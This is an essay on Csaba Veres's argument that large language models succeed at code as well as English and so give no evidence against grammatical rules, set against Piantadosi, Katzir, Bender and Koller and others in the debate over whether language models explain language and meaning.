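# Csaba Veres's "corpus model" paper and the debate over whether large language models explain language

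## Veres's argument from computer code

Csaba Veres is an information scientist in Norway with a background in psycholinguistics. In *Large Language Models are Not Models of Natural Language*, Veres (2022) argues that the success of neural networks at language tasks gives linguists no reason to give up rules of grammar. The same networks also write computer programs, and programming languages have rules of grammar because their designers wrote them down. So skill at a language can't show that the language has no grammar. Veres also proposed calling these systems "corpus models" because, in his view, they model a corpus (a collection of text) rather than language itself.

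Veres did not hide his sympathies. An older University of Bergen page lists two further papers of his, from 2021 and 2023, on the poverty of the stimulus. This is the argument that children hear too little to learn their grammar from data alone, so some of it must be innate. The 2021 paper is titled *You Can't Learn What's Not There*.

### Grammars and networks

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. N-gram models, the older kind, estimate how likely a word is from the few words before it, mostly by counting. Large language models use a neural network and learn by predicting missing or next words across an enormous amount of text. The network represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. In *A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language*, a short summary from May 2022, Veres borrows an example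 from the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. If "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have similar vectors, they will have similar effects on whatever the network computes next. In a classical symbolic system the words are just different symbols, and somebody has to write axioms that make them behave alike.

A generative grammar is a finite set of rules that produces all and only the well-formed sentences of a language. Six rules are enough to see how one works, if we read the arrow as "rewrite as":

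1. S → NP VP (a sentence is a noun phrase and a verb phrase)
2. NP → Det N (a noun phrase is a determiner and a noun)
3. VP → V NP (a verb phrase is a verb and a noun phrase)
4. Det → the
5. N → dog, or cat
6. V → chased

The derivation starts with S, which rule 1 rewrites as NP VP. Rule 2 turns the NP into Det N, and rules 4 and 5 fill in "the dog". Rule 3 turns the VP into V NP, rule 6 supplies "chased", and rules 2, 4 and 5 apply again to supply "the cat". The result is "the dog chased the cat". No sequence of steps leads to "dog the cat chased", so the grammar excludes it. These rules yield only four sentences, but adding the rule VP → knows that S allows one sentence inside another and makes the number of sentences infinite.

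For Noam Chomsky, who founded generative linguistics, such a grammar is a theory of competence, meaning what a speaker knows about the language. Performance is what the speaker actually says, including slips and lapses of memory. In *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, a textbook from the statistical side, Manning and Schütze (1999) write that generative linguists want to describe something in the mind, for which texts are only indirect evidence, while empiricists want to describe the texts and speech themselves.

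Veres describes the ways neural networks can relate to symbolic rules using terms from *On Language and Connectionism*, a 1988 paper in which the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince criticised an early network for language learning. Implementational connectionism is the view that a network carries out the same symbolic rules in another medium. Veres's example is a recurrent network that learned a toy language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by an equal run of b's. Some of its units worked as counters, which is more or less what a programmer would have written by hand. A network like that is compatible with a rule-based theory of grammar. Eliminative connectionism threatens such theories. It holds that networks explain cognition without symbols or rules, and that no part of the computation corresponds to a step in a rule-based theory, so the theory can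 be discarded.

### The claims he was answering

Veres had Manning and Schütze in mind. He quotes them as saying that the cognitive processes behind language are "best formalized as probabilistic processes", but leaves out the rest of the sentence, which allows "some quantitative framework" as a fallback. They also grant that usefulness and validity are different, but then write that the usefulness of statistical models "tends to confirm that there is something right about the basic approach".

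Another target was the computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, an essay replying to remarks Chomsky made at MIT in 2011. Norvig holds that engineering success is "evidence (but not proof)" of a scientifically successful model. He is a strange opponent for a defender of rules, because the models he praises include probabilistic context-free grammars, which are made of rules. In the toy grammar above, with its seventh rule included, we can attach a probability to each choice: 0.8 for VP → V NP against 0.2 for VP → knows that S, and 0.6 for "dog" against 0.4 for "cat". Every other step has probability 1. Then "the dog chased the cat" has probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.192, and the grammar still has all its rules. Norvig rejects the idea that grammaticality is always a matter of yes or no, and one can reject that while keeping phrase structure.

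In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, delivered in 2019, Geoffrey Hinton said machine translation was "really the final nail in the coffin" for symbolic AI. He argued that translation should have been the ideal task for a symbolic system, since its input and output are both symbols, yet the systems that work use big vectors internally.

### The indirect proof

Veres replies with an indirect proof: he assumes the view he opposes and derives something false from it. In steps:

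1. Suppose that when a network without built-in rules succeeds at a language, its success makes it a good rule-free theory of that language.
2. Such networks succeed at the syntax of programming languages.
3. Then they are good rule-free theories of that syntax.
4. But a written grammar determines which strings are valid code. A theory that leaves the grammar out has left out the very thing that makes the strings valid, so step 3 is false.
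5. Therefore the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 4 rests on how people build programming languages. By Veres's account John Backus of IBM took inspiration from Chomsky's phrase structure grammars when he conceived a notation for the syntax of code, now known as Backus-Naur form after him and Peter Naur. A line of it looks like this:

`<expr> ::= x | ( <expr> )`

In words, an expression is either x or an expression in brackets. Brackets must therefore balance, however many there are, so the rule permits `((x))` but not `((x)`. A compiler, which translates code into instructions a machine can run, parses a file using rules like this one and rejects it if parsing fails.

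For step 2 Veres relies on experiments from 2021. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 10,000 programming problems into a benchmark, APPS, and asked language models to solve them in Python. The models mostly failed, but GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), made syntax errors on only about 3% of the introductory problems and about 5% of the competition ones. GPT-3, which Veres says had no training on code, made syntax errors 59% of the time after seeing a few examples. He still takes this as a sign of some ability to write Python. Jacob Austin and colleagues tested models of 244 million to 137 billion parameters on easier problems. The smallest wrote valid Python about 80% of the time, and the larger ones over 90%. Valid programs did not always do what the problem required, but Veres's proof depends only on syntax.

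Programmers who know the rules still mistype, so a linguist who separates competence from performance can't consistently object that a model hasn't mastered the rules because it breaks them in one program out of twenty.

### Does the proof work?

The argument is valid in form, because a general claim is false if it implies something false about even one case. It doesn't matter how many other ways Python differs from English.

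The trouble is in finding someone who held the general claim. Manning and Schütze say "tends to confirm", and Norvig says evidence and not proof. One counterexample doesn't dispose of a claim about evidence, any more than one false positive makes a medical test worthless. (The strong claim did find a defender afterwards, when the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky.)

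The proof can be restated so that it also addresses the weaker claim. Success at English is evidence against rules only if a network is more likely to succeed at a language without rules than at a language with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2018 gave a network a 90% chance of learning to produce a language without rules and a 20% chance of learning to produce one with rules. Success would then multiply the odds against rules by 4.5. Networks have since turned out to be good at code, which certainly has rules. If the 20% therefore rises to 90%, the multiplier falls to 1, and success at English is not evidence either way. The use of code as a control, a case where the answer is already known, is probably the best part of the argument.

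One of Norvig's own examples suits Veres's argument rather well. When n Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices gives the same numbers. Norvig counts the formula and the table as the same theory over that range, but prefers the formula for other reasons, such as that it would still work if Congress added a tenth justice (45 handshakes). To find out whether someone has the formula or the table, we have to ask about more than nine justices, because both give the same answers up to nine.

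Veres's argument is less effective against Hinton. Part of Hinton's claim is about engineering. He says that vectors do the job better than hand-written symbols, and networks that use vectors to write code further support this. Veres's argument applies only where Hinton moves from machines to people, as when he says that these networks learn grammar "the way a little kid learns grammar", just from looking at sentences. But even there, Hinton is claiming that the networks learn grammar, not that there is no grammar to learn.

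### Stipulated rules and hypothetical ones

Veres himself concedes the main weakness in the analogy. The grammar of a programming language is "perfectly known", while the role of generative grammar in natural language is "merely a hypothesis".

This objection is weak against the narrow conclusion that success alone doesn't count against grammar. Code is a useful test because its rules are known, just as a chemist checks an instrument on a sample of known composition. The restated version is more vulnerable, because it assumes that a network's chances of learning Python's rules are a fair guide to its chances of learning the rules English would have, if English has any. Programming languages are designed for machines to parse. English grammar, if Chomsky is right, is much more intricate and partly innate, and someone who believes that should have expected it to be harder for a network to learn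 than Python. For that person, success at English is still evidence, though more against the claim that nobody could learn the rules from text than against the rules themselves.

It is also much less clear for English than for code which strings the rules should allow. A Python compiler accepts or rejects every string, so there is no doubt that a sharp division exists. Manning and Schütze ask readers to judge which of eight sentences from a syntax textbook are grammatical, and report that most people disagree with the textbook on more than one. They take this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to doubt that all of English can be sharply divided into grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

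Python's grammar is a specification that determines which strings are valid, whatever goes on in programmers' heads, while Chomsky's grammar is a theory of what goes on in speakers' heads. Veres's proof establishes that we may learn nothing about the specification from a system that produces valid strings. Whether human speakers use rules is a separate question, which the case of code can't settle because code has no native speakers to compare them with.

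### The dilemma, and the title

In the précis, the argument is a dilemma. If the network learns the grammar of the language, it is an implementation of that grammar, and according to Veres it gives us no more insight into the phenomena than we already have. If it instead learns sophisticated statistics of its training text and extrapolates from them, it can imitate a formal system without having learned the rules, and its success has no bearing on whether natural language has a grammar.

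The first half is convincing for Python, whose grammar is in the manual. It is much weaker for English, whose rules are hypothetical rather than stipulated. Nobody has a complete grammar of English, so if a network had learned one and researchers could read it out, that would be a considerable discovery. The network would also be a model of English in about the fullest sense possible, which contradicts the paper's title.

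The second half of the argument raises a problem that Veres doesn't address. If a system can produce well-formed strings without having the rules, then well-formed output is poor evidence that whatever produced it has rules, and that applies to people too. Linguists have other evidence about speakers, such as their judgements of sentences they have never heard. But the argument from mimicry weakens the inference from fluent speech to a mental grammar as much as it weakens the inference from fluent networks to the absence of one.

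Pinker and Prince also allowed for a case between these two options, where a network neither copies an existing symbolic theory nor eliminates it, but leads theorists to revise its rules. A network that tracked phrases well in common sentences but badly in rare ones might be an example.

So the proof supports the narrow conclusion that success doesn't make something a good theory. It doesn't show that these systems are bad theories, or that they are not models of natural language. To reach that broader conclusion, which the title states, Veres needs a further premise about what a model of language has to do, for instance that it must explain why some strings are well formed and others aren't. Many linguists would accept that premise, but those who want to describe "the texts and the talk" have no reason to.

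Veres changed his wording between versions of the paper. He posted the first on 13 December 2021, with a different abstract and the title that the précis keeps, *Language Models are not Models of Language*. The revision followed on 15 June 2022, and the peer-reviewed version appeared that year in the journal IEEE Access. In the précis, which came between the first version and the revision, he moves from code to English by default, saying that without arguments to the contrary he sees no reason to think natural language is any different. This is reasoning by analogy, so the disanalogy counts directly against it. The revised abstract is more careful. There he targets "eliminative neural models" and concludes that their good performance on clearly symbolic systems rules out using them as an argument against symbols in language. The proof supports that conclusion. But Veres then calls the case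 against the term "language model" a corollary, which it isn't without the further premise. The new title also adds the word "natural", so it makes the broad claim about natural language, whose grammar, unlike that of code, nobody has written down.

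## Whether language models refute Chomsky

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Piantadosi defends the strong claim that Veres had attacked a year earlier. He argues that language models are theories of language, that generative linguists have produced nothing comparable, and that the models succeed without the principles considered necessary in Chomsky's tradition.

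Veres's 60 references include nothing by Piantadosi, and Veres is not in the reference list of Piantadosi's 2023 manuscript, although Piantadosi answers many critics in its postscript. The two share some sources, including John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, who probed a network's internal vectors and found something close to a syntax tree. Piantadosi takes this as evidence that networks discover grammatical structure, but Veres argues that finding a structure inside a network doesn't show that the network computes with it.

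### Piantadosi's case

Piantadosi starts with demonstrations. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier and got a coherent story. He also asked for ten sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Chomsky's example of grammatical nonsense. ChatGPT wrote "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" and nine more with the same structure, though he admits that some, such as the one about black shiny kangaroos, are not really meaningless. A variant of GPT-2 scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a collection of tests covering many grammatical constructions.

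His reason for calling such a system a theory comes from curve fitting. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square. One formula covers both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

At r = 2 this gives 0.25 + 0.25α. If the measured force is 0.25, then α = 0 and the inverse-square law fits. If it is 0.5, then α = 1 and the other law fits. The physicist has chosen between two theories by fitting one parameter. A language model has billions of parameters, and Piantadosi holds that training searches a huge space of theories of language in the same way. He thinks the selected theory is "certainly in there", though it may be very hard to work out from the parameter values.

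Piantadosi then compares Chomsky's principles with how the networks work. Chomsky treats syntax as separate from meaning, whereas the networks store both in the same vectors. He dismissed the probability of a sentence as a useless notion, but the networks learn by estimating probabilities. Generative grammars have discrete rules, while networks compute with continuous quantities. Chomsky's later work derives structure from one simple operation, merge, which joins two elements into one, and Piantadosi sees no such core operation in a network. Above all, Chomsky's followers held that nobody could learn a language without innate constraints on what to look for, yet the networks start with none of the constraints they proposed.

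### What the code argument removes

In his postscript, Piantadosi argues that the models produce grammatical sentences, that they almost certainly do it differently from Chomsky's theories, and that their approach works "really, really well". He concludes that the principles they use are the most promising ones for linguistics, and suggests that these include probability and memorised constructions.

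Veres's argument applies to the claim that language models' success makes probability and memorised constructions the most promising principles for explaining the syntax of human language. The same kind of network writes valid Python, so the same reasoning would make these the most promising principles for Python's syntax too. But Python's syntax is a set of discrete rules in a manual, so the reasoning must be faulty.

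The point about syntax and meaning is particularly weak. Python's syntax is separate from meaning by design, and its parser accepts plenty of programs that do nothing sensible. Networks that mix syntax and meaning in their vectors learned Python anyway, so the fact that a network mixes them is poor evidence that the language does. Similarly, a network's use of continuous quantities is poor evidence that the language itself is continuous. Piantadosi partly allows for this when he says that continuous representations may be the best route to "a hard, discrete grammar". That is a claim about learning, and the Python example supports it, if anything.

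His argument from learnability still holds. If someone says that no learner can acquire a certain kind of system without built-in constraints, one learner that does so is a counterexample, whether or not the system has rules.

Piantadosi also argues from comparison, complaining that generative linguists never entered a grammar in SyntaxGym, so nobody knows how theirs would score. For Python, such a comparison would rightly favor the official grammar, because it classifies every string correctly and the networks sometimes broke its rules. But nobody has an equally accurate grammar of English.

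The code argument also doesn't cover evidence about people. Piantadosi cites a finding that some networks predict nearly 100% of the explainable variation in the brain's responses to sentences, and code provides no control for this because programming languages have no native speakers. The inference is still uncertain. Jon Rawski and J. Baumont objected that such reasoning affirms the consequent, a fallacy that Piantadosi illustrates with swimming, which makes people wet, though a wet person need not have been swimming. He answers that scientific inference is rarely deductive. He is right, but the strength of an inductive argument depends on how plausible the alternative explanations are. The networks' success at code suggests that they may do well on human language without being correct theories of it, much as a wet person may have just had a shower.

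### Replies from Chomsky's side

Chomsky made a similar argument in a 2012 interview that Piantadosi quotes. He imagined replacing the physics department with a computer that analyses endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. The computer would predict the next scene better than any physicist, he said, but would provide no understanding. Veres's example is better in that the networks that write code exist, and we know the grammar they would leave out.

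But most replies to Piantadosi concern what the models can't do. In the New York Times in 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull granted that the models were useful in narrow domains but found "ineradicable defects" in them. Piantadosi notes that models of the time already handled several of the article's examples, including "John is too stubborn to talk to".

*Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) has a more careful version. Katzir gave GPT-4 two sentences about the arrival of a person "that Mary met yesterday". The first adds the clause "that John will talk to Ed about tomorrow", and the second instead adds "that John will talk to Ed about his new idea tomorrow".

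The clause about Mary has a gap after "met", where "the person" would otherwise go. English then requires a gap in the clause about John too. The second sentence fills it with "his new idea" and is ungrammatical, but GPT-4 preferred it. Katzir says a larger model that chose the grammatical sentence would change nothing, because the test is what a learner picks up from roughly as much language as a child hears. He also points out that in every language that linguists have checked, "How did you know the man who broke the window?" cannot have the answer "with a hammer". He sees nothing in a language model that would lead to such a pattern.

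Another of Katzir's arguments is now out of date. People stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" but often work it out given time, so their competence is intact and only their performance has failed. When Katzir told GPT-3.5 to think longer about a similar sentence, it repeated its mistake, and he concluded that a model's failures are always failures of competence. Later models reason at length before answering, which often improves their results.

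Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz object to treating a language model as a theory. In a passage quoted in Hao's *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025), they write that a theory should "elucidate and explain" and that language models largely fail to do either. They also argue that learning over a very broad class of languages takes an infeasible amount of data. Piantadosi replies that each bit of information can halve the set of likely hypotheses. At that rate, 20 bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of about a million, although real sentences may be much less informative.

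Veres distrusts arguments based on what neural networks cannot do. He uses *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on the networks of their day, as a cautionary example. Neural network research shrank for decades, but later networks overcame the limits and the criticism lost its force. Veres calls his own argument "more powerful and permanent" because it starts from what networks do well.

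Chomsky compared language models to a physical theory that amounts to "Anything goes", which fits every law of nature and every impossible one too. Veres likewise calls them "universal mimics". Piantadosi answers that systems with the same power in principle perform very differently in practice. A simple three-layer network can approximate any computable function but is still bad at predicting text, so we learn something when one design works and another doesn't. This is a good answer to Chomsky but a weaker one to Veres, because the design that works for English also works for Python.

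### The older symbolic critique

The classic attack on neural networks also concerns an inability, in this case to handle compositionality, the way a complex expression depends on its parts and their arrangement. Veres takes this attack from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who criticised connectionism in 1988, and from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

A symbolic system infers P from "P and Q" by a rule that depends only on the form, so it works however long or unfamiliar P and Q are. A network makes the same inference because training has associated one pattern with the other, so it may fail on formulas unlike any in its training. A network that has learned to infer P from "P and Q" also won't be able to combine P and Q into "P and Q" unless it is trained to do that too.

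Veres uses this test to classify deep networks as eliminative rather than implementational, so one step of his argument depends on something networks supposedly can't do. His main conclusion would still hold if a network passed the test, because a network that implements rules does not undermine grammar.

### The best case for the models

The connectionist side has better evidence than fluent stories. In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) examine the small and well-studied problem of how speakers know which verbs can describe both an event and someone causing it. We can say "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball". We can also say "The man laughed", but not "Someone laughed the man", and have to use "Someone made the man laugh" instead.

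According to an existing theory called statistical preemption, hearing one form where another would have served is evidence that the other is unacceptable. Roughly, we divide the number of uses of "made someone laugh" by the combined uses of "made someone laugh" and "laughed someone". With invented counts of 95 and 5, the result is 0.95, and the higher it is, the worse "laughed someone" should sound. The prediction holds up fairly well, but researchers must first decide what to count. For example, they must decide whether "She laughed him out of town" is a use of "laughed someone", and whether "She dropped the price" counts for "drop" in the same way as "She dropped the ball".

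Ambridge and Blything asked a version of GPT-3 to rate sentences such as "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark" on a five-point scale. For each verb, they compared the difference between the two ratings with the same difference in adults' ratings. The correlation was 0.92, so the model's differences account for about 85% of the variation in the human ones. They also made up three verbs, for particular ways of laughing, falling and disappearing. The original model was no longer available, but a related one gave the "made" version of each a preference score of about 75 out of 100.

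The code argument does not affect this result, because the result concerns graded human judgements rather than fluent output, and there are rival theories to compare it with. Ambridge and Blything conclude that "the model is the theory". They answer the complaint that nobody knows what the model is doing by saying that every detail is in the computer code.

Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, thinks they have confused how the network is trained with what the trained network does with verbs. The code explains only the training. Suppose engineers built a perfect replica of a human brain. It would give the same ratings as the 48 Liverpool students in the original experiment, but it would not be a theory of language, because a theory contains statements about its subject that someone can test and reject.

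Müller seems right that the trained network is not a theory of language. The training code is harder to dismiss, because it amounts to a testable claim that a network trained this way on this text will make human-like judgements. But much the same procedure learns Python, so it is a general theory of learning that includes nothing specific to verbs. Ambridge and Blything might be quite happy with a theory that general.

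Müller thinks that by 1974 psycholinguists had already undermined Chomsky's transformations, the operations that turn one sentence structure into another. In his view, language models don't refute Chomsky, because they learn too differently from children, but their success makes it more plausible that people need no innate knowledge of language.

### The poverty of the stimulus

That takes us to the part of Piantadosi's case that Veres's proof doesn't address. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets out the argument for innate knowledge in five steps, which in plainer words are:

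1. A child has to find the right generalisation among many candidates.
2. What the child hears is limited, noisy and sometimes misleading, and doesn't rule out most of the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably find the right one anyway.
4. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.
5. So children must have built-in biases specific to language.

The standard example is how speakers form questions. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, a speaker moves one "is" to the front. A child who moved the first one would say "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on sentence structure rather than word order. Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences of this kind to work out that rule. ChatGPT formed the accordion question correctly when Piantadosi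 tried it.

It has always been hard to tell what a given body of speech contains evidence for. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, note that neural networks seem to offer a way to find out. If a network without the proposed bias learns the rule from text, then the text contained enough evidence for at least one learner without that bias.

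This is why Veres's remark about implementational systems is hard to accept. He calls them "theoretically uninteresting" because they are compatible with a grammar of rules. But Chomsky believes two separate things, that English has rules and that children are born with some of them. A network that learned a real phrase structure grammar from a child-sized amount of text would be strong evidence for the first belief and against the second.

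Code already provides a modest example. Jacob Austin and colleagues suggested that their models had learned the grammar of Python from data. Veres sees that this would make the networks implementational, and he rejects it. He argues that the simplest hypothesis is that one mechanism handles both code and English, and that this mechanism does not learn a grammar. He gives little evidence for the second claim.

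One serious reservation is that, by Piantadosi's own estimate, the models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child gets. He replies that most of this data probably goes toward learning about the world, and cites work in which 10 to 100 million words were enough to learn most of the syntax. Hao's reservation, also serious, is that the bad accordion question is a mistake we would expect from a learner who forms questions by moving words, which most language models don't do. The good question also looks more like ordinary text, so a model that ranks it higher may not have solved the child's problem.

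Veres and Sampson addressed this question in *Self supervised learning and the poverty of the stimulus*, published in *Data & Knowledge Engineering* in 2023. In self-supervised training, a network guesses a word in a text and then checks the guess against the real one. This matters because poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments usually assume that children hear correct sentences but get no reliable corrections. *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024) explains that self-supervision gets an error signal from correct sentences alone.

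Sampson and Veres had already published experiments under almost the same title, *You Can't Learn What's Not There* (2021). They start from the verbs "spray" and "drizzle". We can spray or drizzle water on a plant, and we can spray the plant with water, but we can't "drizzle the plant with water". They hypothesized that ordinary input doesn't show which verbs allow both patterns. They tested two self-supervised models and found little evidence that either could learn the right judgements, which fits the poverty of the stimulus argument.

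A year later, Veres called this kind of argument less permanent. Although a network's success can show that the information is in the text, its failure may only show that this particular network didn't find it. Ambridge and Blything's result strengthens that worry. They tested a different pattern, so their result doesn't contradict the 2021 finding, but "laugh" and "drizzle" pose much the same problem, and a newer model handled "laugh" very well.

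### The exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue that it is a mistake either to ignore language models or to discard linguistic theory because engineers did without it. They cite Piantadosi for the second position. They don't consider language models a complete theory of language, but they think nobody else has one either. In their view, the models show that a learner can acquire much of a language from graded patterns in how it is used, and linguists are still the people who know which patterns to look for.

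Katzir complains that the models confuse what is likely with what is grammatical. One reply is that a test of grammar has to keep the words the same and change only the grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the ungrammatical sentence about 64 times as likely, because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare words. In tests that compare sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", GPT-2 nearly always prefers the right verb.

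Futrell and Mahowald also describe a position very close to Veres's, though they attribute it to others. On this view, neural networks may fit language the way Ptolemy's system fit the planets. Ptolemy could match the motion of any planet by adding epicycles (circles upon circles), so his success revealed nothing about how planets really move. Futrell and Mahowald find this view short-sighted because the models learn real linguistic structure and not just surface patterns. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the models only mimic language, but Veres can accept it, since the models learn real structure from code as well.

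The journal printed the article in 2026 with 25 commentaries and a response from Futrell and Mahowald. In the title of their commentary, Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong deny that large language models are about natural language. Their position resembles Veres's, but their reasoning is different. They call the models useless for linguistics because the models are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words. They say human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, grows with very little input and readily distinguishes real languages from impossible ones. Experiments can test some of these claims, and a network that learned from less data would weaken their case. Veres could concede that such a network was possible and still deny that its success was evidence against rules.

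## Meaning, understanding and the name "corpus model"

The most prominent person to adopt Veres's term is Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. She came to it from a different dispute, about whether language models understand anything. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of a language has no way to learn its meaning. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

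### Form, meaning and an octopus

By form they mean anything we can observe of language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation between a form and something outside language, which they write as

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning what speakers want to get across. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i, and understanding e means inferring i from e. For example, "It's cold in here" can convey a wish that someone would shut the window. The same words have a conventional meaning that stays constant across occasions, roughly that the temperature is low. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their conventional meanings. A listener works out the conventional meaning, then uses the situation and a guess about the speaker's state of mind to infer the intent.

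Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contains many expressions (e), but not the speakers' communicative intents (i) or the expressions' conventional meanings (s). They conclude that such a system can't learn how expressions relate to either, however much text it is trained on. They exempt systems that also learn from photographs, interaction or texts that people have labelled, which probably covers most of today's chatbots.

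In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and poses as B. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she makes sense of the answer herself. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which returned "You're not going to get away with this!"

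The bear example is the weakest part of the octopus story. The octopus has only heard two people chatting, whereas the web is full of advice about bears, and present-day chatbots can pass it on. Bender and Koller anticipate this objection and argue that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But that follows only if the octopus can't generalise, and they allow that it might be able to.

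Bender (2023) gives a version with far more text in *ChatGP-why*, a talk from that September. She asks whether you could learn Thai in the National Library of Thailand if you had unlimited time and food but no company, and someone had removed every picture and every text that isn't in Thai. Bender thinks the only strategies that work bring in outside information, for example by recognising the translation of a book you know well. That seems right about what Thai words stand for, but a patient reader might still work out other parts of meaning, such as which statements follow from which.

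### Two uses of code

Bender and Koller also use programming languages, but for a different purpose from Veres. They imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and nothing else. On their account, the meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the meaning of a program that doubles a number includes the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 6). They call it "ridiculous" to ask the model to run such a program, because nothing in its training data shows what running a program does.

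Colleagues pointed out to them that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check whether other code works. A line like this one records that 2 should give 4:

`assert twice(2) == 4;`

Bender and Koller answer that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret such tests. It isn't clear why, since a model that has to predict the 4 at the end of that line will do better if it keeps track of what `twice` does, whether or not the line is labelled as a test.

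Bender and Koller's argument is about what a model can learn, while Veres's is about what we can infer from a model's success. One can accept either argument without the other. Bender and Koller grant that models learn a good deal of syntax, including agreement between subjects and verbs. Someone could agree with them that a model doesn't understand its own sentences and still treat its mastery of agreement as evidence against rules of grammar, which is the inference Veres attacks. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT understands every word could also accept that its fluency is no evidence against grammar, since it is fluent in Python too.

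New results could also more easily count against Bender and Koller's argument, because they predict that a system without meaning will eventually fail. But they sometimes interpret a success in a way that leaves the argument intact. For example, some translation systems learn from unpaired texts in two languages, with no examples of translation. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would suggest that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent, but if they treated every success that way, it is hard to see what could count against their view.

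### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that what our words refer to depends partly on things outside our heads. In one of their examples, Lucy picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has never had any contact with Peano, a mathematician, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she uses the name, since otherwise her belief wouldn't be a false belief about him. She is connected to him through the community she got the name from.

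A language model gets its words from the same community. Its training data consists of strings "with natural histories", and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. On this view, the octopus might refer to coconuts even though it can't pick one out from a row of objects, just as Lucy can refer to Peano even though she couldn't pick him out from a row of mathematicians.

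*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but not this conclusion. Lucy can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, and her intention may be part of what makes the name refer. If so, a model that has no intentions can't refer just by having the right words. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Bender and Koller were asking for more than reference, which Lucy achieves while understanding very little about Peano.

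Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied differently in 2022. They argued, according to Ladyman and Nefdt's *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, that a model could grasp meaning through the roles concepts play in inference, without referring to external objects. On this view, knowing what "aunt" means is largely knowing that an aunt is a parent's sister. Their argument rejects Bender and Koller's definition of meaning but not their reasoning from it. Bender and Koller had expected people to dispute the definition, and answered that limiting meaning to relations within language ignores a core function of language, conveying what speakers intend.

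A recent experiment tests a cruder claim, made in 2021 by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, that language models are "stochastic parrots" that stitch linguistic forms together without reference to meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of invented languages and asked for text that followed the rules. They tested one of the models in two settings. They gave no examples and chose rules that go against the patterns of ordinary text, so a system that only recycled familiar word sequences should have failed. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

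Zimmerman and colleagues call this proof that some abstraction exists, but not evidence of human-equivalent understanding. It is good evidence against the crude claim but weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument, because a description of an invented language is itself text, and a model can follow it without connecting any word to the world. Bender and Koller's argument also concerns systems that learn only by predicting text. Zimmerman and colleagues included Llama to represent such systems, and it moved less toward the rules.

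### Why Veres prefers "corpus model"

Veres's reasons for the name have little to do with meaning. He starts from the fact that a model's results depend on which texts its developers choose. GPT-3's developers, for example, used Common Crawl, a collection of text from 12 years of web crawling. They filtered it, partly by comparing it with text from books, and got better results from the filtered version than from the raw one.

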